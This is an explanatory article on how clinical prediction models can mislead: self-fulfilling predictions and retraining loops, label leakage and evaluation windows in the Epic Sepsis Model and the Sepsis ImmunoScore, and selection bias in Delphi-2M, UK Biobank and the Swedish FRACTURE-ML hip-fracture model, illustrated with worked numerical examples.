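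If the model is calibrated before deployment, f(x) equals μ₀(x), and if it is also calibrated afterwards, f(x) equals μ_f(x). The left side is then zero, so at least one factor on the right must be zero. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the treatment does not affect that group's survival.

Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far. Suppose radiotherapy had no effect on survival in patients with slow-growing tumours, and the centre used growth rate to identify those patients and stopped giving radiotherapy only to them. Survival would remain at 70% and 50%, and the model would stay perfectly calibrated, but half the patients would avoid the side effects.

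The proof, given in full in an earlier version of the paper (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023), also depends on there being only two groups. In a model with many features, patients with the same prediction can respond differently. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted survival of 50%, losing a treatment raises survival from 50% to 60% for half and lowers it to 40% for the other half. The prediction is still right on average, but the policy has harmed half of these patients.

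### Monitoring a model in use

A model's accuracy can rise when patients are harmed and fall when they benefit, so a hospital also has to monitor treatments and outcomes. At the cancer centre, the share of patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy fell from 100% to zero, and their survival fell from 50% to 30%. Anyone tracking those numbers would have had reason to worry. Balcarcel and colleagues add that hospitals should record how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model seems to get worse, it may be preventing the outcomes it predicts.

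According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring that American and European regulators describe mostly concerns predictive performance. Advocates of stricter monitoring have also focused on the data and the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for changes in both. It also recommends tracking treatment patterns and patient outcomes, but leaves causal analysis to future work.

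Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead, because other things may change over the same period. Survival at the centre might have fallen because a new drug ran short, or stayed level because better nursing offset the model's harm. A cluster randomised trial avoids this problem, because the clinicians with and without the model work at the same time. In the invented example, survival in such a trial would be 50% with the model and 60% without it.

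But trials can take years, and developers may want to update the model in the meantime. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial of an earlier model to set limits on the effect of a new one. Its central assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. In a simulation based on data from bail decisions, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the method estimated that using a retrained model would give a result between 0.62 and 0.74. The true value was 0.73, and an earlier method gave a range three times as wide.

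The method suits diagnosis because a prediction of pneumonia does not change whether the patient has it. But doctors who act on the radiotherapy model's survival predictions can change who survives, so the method does not suit that model. A prediction of early death can be correct and still be the reason a patient loses an effective treatment, which contradicts the central assumption.

### Retraining on data the model has shaped

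Developers often respond to miscalibration by retraining the model on recent patients. If the cancer centre does this, the new model predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 30% for fast ones. It is well calibrated, its AUC is 0.70, and the centre still treats only the slow tumours. Because the policy no longer changes, the model will stay calibrated. Neither its calibration nor its AUC will show that patients with fast tumours used to do better.

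Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar loop in intensive care. In extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine takes over from failing lungs. Suppose a hospital does not offer this treatment to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore do not use the machine for such patients, who then die. When developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, its prediction falls to 0%. The machines may have improved, but the hospital will not find out whether they could now save these patients.

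Retraining the sepsis model could make staff repeatedly start and stop a useful treatment. Suppose they treat patients whose predicted risk of low blood pressure is above 20%. The original model predicts 30% for the flagged patients, so staff treat them, and 15% develop low blood pressure. The retrained model predicts 15%, so staff stop the treatment and the rate returns to 30%. Another round of retraining starts the cycle again. Computer scientists study such problems under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which each new model changes the data and soon needs retraining.

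No single prediction is accurate for the flagged patients, because staff treat them if it is above 20%, and 15% then become ill, but don't treat them if it is 20% or below, and 30% then become ill. Yet Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence outcomes, and adds that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. On this ward, a model could predict slightly over 20% for two-thirds of the flagged patients, chosen at random, and slightly under 20% for the rest. Overall, 20% would become ill, as predicted, but a third of the patients would miss a treatment that halves their risk.

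In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the data fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the data are falsely reassuring. They also find that retraining on distorted data can improve the mathematical guarantees for new people. These guarantees would not protect patients at the cancer centre, because they concern the accuracy of predictions.

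*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would stop the prediction for fast tumours from falling towards 30%, but it would also discount the centre's only evidence of what happens to these patients without radiotherapy. Doctors' judgements that treatment was futile may have influenced the older records too.

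The centre would do better to keep both sets of records and note who received treatment. If nothing else had changed, it could then estimate that radiotherapy raises survival among patients with fast tumours from 30% to 50%. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict the outcome under each treatment, ideally trained on data from randomised trials. They rank models that ignore treatment as the least desirable.

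### Beyond two groups and a strict rule

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one. Suppose the centre had previously treated half of each group at random, and radiotherapy added 20 points to survival in both. Survival was then 60% for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. Once the centre treats only slow tumours, survival is 70% and 30%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, as before, but overall survival stays at 50% because one group gained what the other lost. If radiotherapy helped patients with slow tumours more than those with fast ones, the policy would save lives overall but still harm patients with fast tumours. We could not tell from a rising AUC whether the policy did more harm than good.

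Doctors may also overrule the threshold. If the original centre, which used to treat everyone, continued to treat half of the fast tumours, overall survival would fall to 55% and the AUC would rise to 0.65, about half the change in each that would occur if doctors always followed the threshold. A change in the mix of patients can also alter the AUC by itself. If the share of slow tumours dropped from a half to a fifth under the old policy, the AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.56, although no patient's treatment or chance of survival had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave features with more than two values, mixed past policies and rules without a threshold to future work. A model with a good AUC can still do harm in these more realistic cases, but the table for diagnosing that harm is much less reliable.

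When the paper appeared in April 2025, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science in Edinburgh, described a hospital that predicts recovery after knee replacement, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. The hospital plans to give intensive rehabilitation to the patients who would benefit most, but because places are scarce, it gives the places to those with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted. Here care changes for both groups, so a higher AUC could reflect better recovery in one, worse recovery in the other, or both.

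Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, warned in the same collection that the groups most at risk are those whom doctors have undertreated in the past. A model accurately predicts poor outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold treatment again because of the prediction. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that research on fairness in AI has largely neglected such problems, and that developers, users and regulators are all responsible for managing them.

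Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics in Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the National Health Service did not yet use AI very widely to predict outcomes. It more often used AI to help staff read scans, where he considered the problem less acute. The main risks there are missed diagnoses and false alarms, which approval processes already examine.

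## The Epic Sepsis Model and the doctor's suspicion in the record

The radiotherapy model did harm by changing what doctors did, but doctors also influence models, because the tests and drugs they order become part of the data. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. It warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, which is life-threatening because the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so a warning is most useful before a doctor suspects sepsis.

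Epic released the model in 2018 as part of its record software. The company developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. The first version uses logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alert. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used a revised one (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

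### What a test order reveals

A doctor who orders a blood culture, which checks the blood for bacteria, usually suspects a serious infection. The order appears in the record even if the doctor never writes the suspicion down. A model trained to predict sepsis will learn that such orders are good predictors. But a doctor who has just tested a patient for sepsis gains little from an alert that the patient may have it. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. The first version of Epic's model was especially prone to it, since its inputs included antibiotics.

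In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival. For 233 of the tests, having had the test, whatever the result, was associated with whether the patient survived. Patients who had the test were usually more likely to die, but those who had a cholesterol test, which doctors often order at routine check-ups, were less likely to.

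The team then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind). For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom test anyone at 4 am unless they are worried. The finding shows that a model given raw records can learn a great deal from doctors' behaviour, but the models were deliberately simple, so it does not show that results are unimportant.

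Researchers can also mistake this behaviour for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed the rhythm to the body clock, but it turned out to arise at least partly because staff tested the sicker patients more often.

### Why a missing value carries information

If doctors test the patients they worry about, a missing result suggests that nobody was worried. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. Replacing missing results with estimates does not fully hide this pattern. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a model could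 still partly detect from the filled-in data which tests doctors had ordered.

A blank is informative only while doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Suppose doctors order a lactate test, another common check for sepsis, for 100 of 1,000 patients. Of these, 30 develop sepsis, as do 9 of the other 900. A model that uses only the presence of the test predicts a risk of 30% for tested patients and 1% for the rest, and its AUC is 0.85. The hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival. For the same 1,000 patients, the model now predicts a risk of 30% each, or 300 cases in all, when 39 occur, and its AUC falls to 0.5.

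Hospitals do change their habits in this way. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that 38% of the lactate orders for patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan's hospital came from ready-made sets of orders. They add that an American quality measure encourages hospitals to treat sepsis early. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model that uses ordering patterns may work only at the hospitals where it was built, and they say developers should update it as practice changes.

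### Two studies in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). It caught 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics. Staff therefore received alerts for 38 patients for every one who might have been treated earlier because of an alert.

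According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition and timing of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

Kamran and colleagues then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The team calculated the model's accuracy for three evaluation windows, using its highest score in each stay.

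| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An invented patient shows why the window matters so much.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Admission | 2 |
| 12:00 | | 3 |
| 13:00 | Doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics | |
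| 14:00 | | 9 |
| 15:00 | Patient meets the sepsis criteria | |
| 17:00 | | 25 |

The model should rank her above a patient who never develops sepsis and whose highest score is 5. It does so when her highest score is taken over the whole stay (25) or before she meets the criteria (9), but not when it is taken before the doctor's order (3). Each wrong ranking of this kind lowers the AUC. With a threshold of 6, the alert arrives at 14:00, an hour after the doctor acted.

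Press accounts give a different last figure. Becker's Hospital Review and the university's own announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, both reported that accuracy fell from 87% to 62% and then to 53%. The 53% is the AUC for predictions made before a blood culture order, without accounting for other signs of treatment. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases. Becker's misread the AUC of 0.87 as meaning that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients.

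Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, with a median of 22 orders per patient with sepsis instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

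The length of the window also matters. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours and had many more chances of a high score. This makes the model look worse at ranking patients than it would if everyone had the same number of scores. The false alarms still occurred, however, and 5% of patients flagged before any sign of treatment had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients.

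### Other hospitals and Epic's reply

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments during 2023. The model's first version triggered an alert in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, or 41%. When only sepsis within six hours was counted, it detected 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

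Results vary considerably between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from very ill patients' other problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found an average AUC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

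In response to the 2024 Michigan study, a company spokesperson told Becker's that the model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% at hospitals using it and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes. Dutta and colleagues trace the 44% to a study that compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced alerts and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff look harder for sepsis, they also record milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis, of whom 20 die, and later also records 50 patients with mild sepsis it would previously have overlooked, of whom one dies. The odds of death among recorded patients fall by 35%, although no lives have been saved.

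The claim about antibiotics has better support. Epic (2021) cited a study in a critical care journal that found faster treatment and better outcomes. The study was apparently a randomised trial in an emergency department where pharmacists also received the alerts. A late alert can still help if the doctor suspects sepsis but the antibiotics have not arrived. However, Kamran and colleagues cite researchers who found no improvement in time to antibiotics at another hospital.

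### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
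| AUC before signs of suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

The thresholds in the third row, set to catch 60% of cases, ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. The first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 for the same patients, so the revision is a clear improvement. The revision's accuracy also fell much less when Wong and colleagues removed the scores that came after a doctor's first order.

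Even so, doctors' decisions affect the result because they help define the outcome. Under Sepsis-3, the definition Wong and colleagues used, a patient has sepsis only if staff take a culture, give antibiotics and record signs of organ damage. If nobody notices a patient's sepsis, she counts as not having it, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts can also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues consider this unlikely to have inflated their results much, since sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version.

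Dutta and colleagues avoided the second problem by running the revised model in nine hospitals without showing staff its scores. They repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had devised and reported no significant loss of accuracy when they used only scores from before treatment. But under Sepsis-3 they dated the start of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so removing scores generated after those orders could hardly make a difference. When they removed scores generated after the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

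The choice of patients also affects the AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall AUC therefore partly reflects how well the model distinguishes people with minor complaints from people ill enough to admit, which doctors can do without it.

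### A score for patients already under suspicion

In April 2024 the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, became the first AI tool for sepsis that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised for sale. It estimates the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues explain in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that it is meant for patients in whom a doctor already suspects infection, as shown, for example, by a blood culture order.

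Every patient in their study had a blood culture order, so the model could not use the order to distinguish between patients. The model's 22 inputs are age, vital signs and laboratory results, including two markers of inflammation. The developers deliberately left out treatments and clinicians' subjective judgements, which vary between hospitals. Vital signs must come from the previous six hours and laboratory results from the previous 24.

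The AUC was 0.81 among 698 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied training data. Clinicians reviewed the full charts to decide which patients had sepsis. The score sorts patients into four bands, in which 3%, 13%, 37% and 70% had sepsis. The AUC was 0.84 for sepsis already present at the first evaluation and 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84) for sepsis that developed later, though only 52 patients were in the second group.

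These figures look lower than the revised Epic model's, but the task is harder, because the easiest patients to rule out never get a blood culture. The ImmunoScore cannot find patients whom nobody suspects, and restricting the data to people who had a particular test creates its own selection problems. Some measurements may be taken up to three and a half hours after the culture order, when early treatment could already have changed a patient's blood pressure. The study did not examine whether doctors who saw the score treated patients better.

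### Fixing the moment of prediction

Developers can prevent much of this confusion by fixing the moment of prediction before they build or test a model. They choose a time when staff could act on the score, such as four hours after arrival. The model may use only what the record contained by then, so a prediction at 14:00 cannot use the result of a blood sample taken at 13:50 if the result arrived at 14:30. The outcome is sepsis within a set period afterwards, such as eight hours, which is the same for every patient.

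When a model runs throughout a stay, researchers can repeat the test at fixed moments. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did this with the revised Epic model, using 31,951 encounters at three hospitals around Boston. They first used the usual method, taking the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for the others. The AUC was 0.86. Then, every hour from two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with six under the usual method.

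The usual method depends on knowing which eight hours will precede sepsis, which nobody on the ward can know at the time. It also makes the model look better when patients without sepsis leave quickly. In this study, those patients stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, whereas in the 2024 Michigan study they stayed for days. Suppose each score has an independent 1% chance of setting off a false alarm. A patient with 11 scores, the median at MetroHealth, has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a patient with 93, the median at Michigan, has a 61% chance. The smaller number of scores per patient may be one reason the AUC was higher at MetroHealth.

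Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to spare staff repeated alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. They used the model without local retraining, so hospitals that retrain it might get better results. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours of each score. But they appear to have pooled scores from all stages of a stay, which raises a model's AUC if it gives higher scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common.

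Fixing the moment of prediction does not remove doctors' suspicion that is already in the record. A model predicting at 14:00 can legitimately use a blood culture order from 13:00, but whether it should depends on its purpose. To find patients whom nobody yet suspects of having sepsis, developers should train and test the model on patients without such orders at the moment of prediction. Kamran and colleagues warn that a model trained on data from after treatment began may rely on clues from doctors. To help doctors judge patients they already suspect, developers can make the order itself the moment of prediction, provided that the model uses no later data.

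## Delphi-2M, FRACTURE-ML and the people missing from the data

The sepsis models were built for hospital patients, whom hospital records cover well. Predicting disease in the general population is harder, because some people decline to take part in research, seldom see a doctor or die before anyone collects their data. Delphi-2M, a recent model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases, was trained on data from volunteers in UK Biobank, a research study of about 500,000 people. FRACTURE-ML, a recent model that predicts hip fractures, was instead trained on registers that cover nearly all residents of Sweden aged 50 or over.

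### A model trained on volunteers

In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. Their model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's past diagnoses, their age at each one, and their sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol intake to predict which diagnosis will come next and when. Epic's Comet similarly predicts the next code in a patient's record.

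The model calculates a daily rate λ for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The chance that a particular event comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The chance that it happens within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25λ), so a rate of 0.0001 per day means a yearly risk of 3.6%. The model treats rates as constant between events, so the team inserted artificial "no event" entries, on average one every five years, to let the rates change as a healthy person aged.

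Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants and tested it on the other 100,639. The average AUC was 0.76 among people of the same sex and similar age. Some of these predictions came shortly before the diagnosis, when related illnesses were already in the record. For diagnoses ten years ahead, the AUC fell to 0.70. The model predicted diabetes less well than HbA1c, a single blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months.

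The team then applied the model, unchanged, to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80, using their register entries up to the start of 2016 to predict new diagnoses during 2017. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in an equivalent UK Biobank test that also left a year's gap before counting outcomes. The 0.76 comes from an easier test, so comparing the Danish result with it would exaggerate the drop.

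Even this small drop may have causes other than volunteering. The Danish data had no information on lifestyle and came from hospitals and death certificates, whereas UK Biobank also has diagnoses from general practitioners and from participants themselves. Most people in the British test also had earlier records in the training data. The AUC also measures only how well a model ranks people by risk, so if a model trained on healthy volunteers gave every Dane half the correct risk, its AUC would be the same as if it had given the correct risks.

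### Recruitment, survival and gaps in the records

UK Biobank invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the participants with people in the 2011 census who would have been eligible. Only 4.4% of participants reported poor health, against 9.3% in the census, although the participants were about three and a half years older. Some relationships changed direction. People born before 1950 were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but half a point less likely in UK Biobank.

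Participants also had to be alive when they enrolled, so the data contain no deaths before enrolment. Someone who died of cancer at 45 could not join at 55, so both the cancer and the death are missing. This distorts Delphi-2M's estimates of mortality and of the diseases that most often kill.

Staff recorded smoking, alcohol intake and body mass index at enrolment, exactly when deaths start to appear in the data. A model could therefore learn that having one's smoking habits recorded, whatever they are, raises the risk of death. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight that the model could learn.

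Gaps in the records also affect Delphi-2M's predictions. UK Biobank combines several sources, and not every source was available for every participant throughout life. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, Delphi-2M predicts rates that are on average ten times higher in people who have some other hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times higher. People who have been in hospital are sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues attribute part of the difference to missing data, which makes participants whose hospital records are missing look healthier than they are.

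Other models can also look wrong when they are tested on volunteers. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that three models tended to overestimate cardiovascular risk in UK Biobank, and warned of overtreatment. But these volunteers are healthier than the patients for whom doctors use the models, and some probably also lowered their risk with treatment after enrolment. Researchers can't fully check this because UK Biobank lacks complete prescription data for that period, as *Sex inequalities in cardiovascular risk prediction* points out. Prostate cancer, by contrast, is more common in UK Biobank than in the population, so a model that predicts it well for the population appears to underestimate the volunteers' risk, according to *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*.

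### A model trained on a whole population

Swedish registers do not depend on volunteers. In *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues (2026) linked hospital diagnoses, prescriptions, deaths and social data for 3,542,647 people aged 50 or over. They gave each person a random starting date between 2011 and 2013 and followed them to the end of 2021. By then, 142,327 had broken a hip. They used a quarter of the people to choose 2,500 variables from 139,980 candidates, built the models on another 65% and tested them on the remaining 10%.

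FRACTURE-ML uses DeepSurv, a neural network version of Cox regression, which is a standard method that multiplies a baseline rate by a factor for each characteristic. The AUC was 0.89 for fractures within one year, 0.88 within two, 0.85 within five and 0.82 within ten. A version with only 35 variables reached 0.88 at one year, and ordinary Cox regression reached 0.87. The Cox models were about as well calibrated, so the neural network and the extra variables added very little.

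Age was the most important predictor. People who broke a hip were on average 77.5 years old at the start, compared with 65.4 for the others. A rough calculation from these averages and the spread of ages suggests that age alone would have an AUC of about 0.80 over the whole follow-up, close to the full model's 0.82 at ten years.

Axelsson and colleagues compared the model with fracture liaison services rather than with age. These services offer assessment and treatment to people who have recently broken a bone. The researchers represented them with a rule that flags anyone who had a fracture in the past year. The table applies their results to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would break a hip within two years.

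| | Fracture in the past year | FRACTURE-ML with 35 variables |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 2,100 | 22,610 |
| Hip fractures among them | 120 | 830 |
| Share of flagged people who break a hip | 5.7% | 3.7% |

The model finds seven times as many future fractures but flags eleven times as many people. Axelsson and colleagues call the drop in specificity from 98% to 78% limited, yet the extra assessments would be a heavy burden. To catch 80% of the fractures among Sweden's 739,352 women aged 65 to 79, doctors would have to follow up 344,201 of them, of whom 1.3% would break a hip within two years.

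The study excluded anyone who had been prescribed osteoporosis drugs in the previous two years. This makes sense for a tool meant to find untreated people, but it also removes patients whom a fracture liaison service had already found and treated, so the comparison leaves out some of the services' successes. Axelsson and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary.

Nobody has yet tested FRACTURE-ML outside Sweden or on Swedes from a different period. A similar Danish model, FREM, consistently overestimated the risk of hip fracture in external validation. Axelsson and colleagues describe FRACTURE-ML as the most accurate hip fracture model so far, but they also cite CFracture, a British model with AUCs of 0.91 for women and 0.89 for men. CFracture needs data on weight and smoking, which the Swedish registers lack, and AUCs from populations with different age ranges are hard to compare.

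### What whole-population data still miss

Everyone in the Swedish study had gone two years without osteoporosis drugs when follow-up began, but many could start them later. The researchers ended follow-up only at death, emigration or the end of 2021, so people who started treatment stayed in the data. Like QRISK3, FRACTURE-ML therefore predicts risk under current care. If a group's risk would be 10% without drugs, and doctors soon treat 30% of the group with drugs that reduce risk by 40%, the risk recorded in the registers will be 8.8%.

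Registers also miss disease that nobody has diagnosed. A hip fracture nearly always leads to surgery, so the outcome in FRACTURE-ML is reliable, but the diagnoses it uses as predictors come only from hospital visits. Someone with fragile bones who avoids doctors therefore looks healthy in the data. The problem is more serious for Delphi-2M because it also predicts diagnoses, so its "risk of diabetes" is the chance of a recorded diabetes diagnosis.

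UK Biobank has an advantage over registers here because it tested participants' blood at enrolment whether or not a doctor saw a need. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the test results with the medical records of 186,449 participants.

| Blood result at enrolment | No earlier record of the condition | Of these, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes range | 19% | 81% |
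| Chronic kidney disease range | 32% | 55% |
| Anaemia range | 62% | 31% |

A single abnormal result is not enough for a diagnosis. Among people with anaemia-range results who still had no record of anaemia at a repeat visit a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. But records were not missing at random, since anaemia was more likely to be recorded within five years in deprived areas and among non-white participants. The severity of the anaemia did not explain this.

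Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal results than models trained on the blood tests themselves. Researchers usually check such models by seeing who later receives a diagnosis, but this can also lead them to choose the wrong model. Of the anaemia models built with one method, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood results were in the anaemia range at the time.

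Most registers have no such universal blood test. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) tries to do without one by treating kidney disease as a hidden condition that doctors discover sooner in some people than in others, and adjusting the risk model accordingly. The correction depends on assumptions about who gets tested, and the records alone are not enough to confirm those assumptions.

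### When selection spoils a prediction

A prediction can be right even when people are missing from the data. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, restates the known result that if selection depends only on the predictors in the model, the risk for people with given predictors is the same in the data as in the population. The two risks can differ when selection also depends on something outside the model that is related to the outcome.

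In an invented population of 2,000 people, half smoke, and half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers are frail. Frail people and smokers are both less likely to volunteer for a study.

| | Population | Volunteers | Ten-year risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust non-smokers | 500 | 200 | 10% |
| Frail non-smokers | 500 | 100 | 40% |
| Robust smokers | 500 | 100 | 15% |
| Frail smokers | 500 | 20 | 45% |

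In the population, 25% of non-smokers and 30% of smokers die. Among the volunteers, 60 of 300 non-smokers and 24 of 120 smokers die, which is 20% in both groups. A model trained on the volunteers with smoking as its only predictor will predict a 20% risk for both groups, which is too low and makes smoking look harmless. Volunteering is a collider because smoking and frailty both affect it. Smoking and frailty are unrelated in the population, but among the volunteers a third of non-smokers are frail, compared with a sixth of smokers.

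If smoking alone had influenced who volunteered, half the volunteers in each group would have been frail, and the model would have correctly predicted risks of 25% and 30%. A model that includes frailty is also correct, even with the volunteers in the table, because the volunteers in each row have the same risk as everyone else in that row.

But its estimate for frail smokers would be very uncertain, because it rests on nine deaths among 20 people (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 66%). This is one reason Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, still count selection on the predictors as a bias. They propose a second model that estimates whether a new patient resembles the people in the study, so that the first model makes predictions only for those who do. In their tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, this worked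 better than existing corrections. In the invented population, however, it would probably leave frail smokers, who have the highest risk, without a prediction.

### Reweighting volunteers

Another remedy is to weight each volunteer by the inverse of the chance that someone like them takes part. In the invented study, 40% of robust non-smokers volunteered, so each counts as 2.5 people. Frail non-smokers and robust smokers count as five each, and frail smokers as 25. Each group then adds up to 500, and the estimated risks return to 25% for non-smokers and 30% for smokers.

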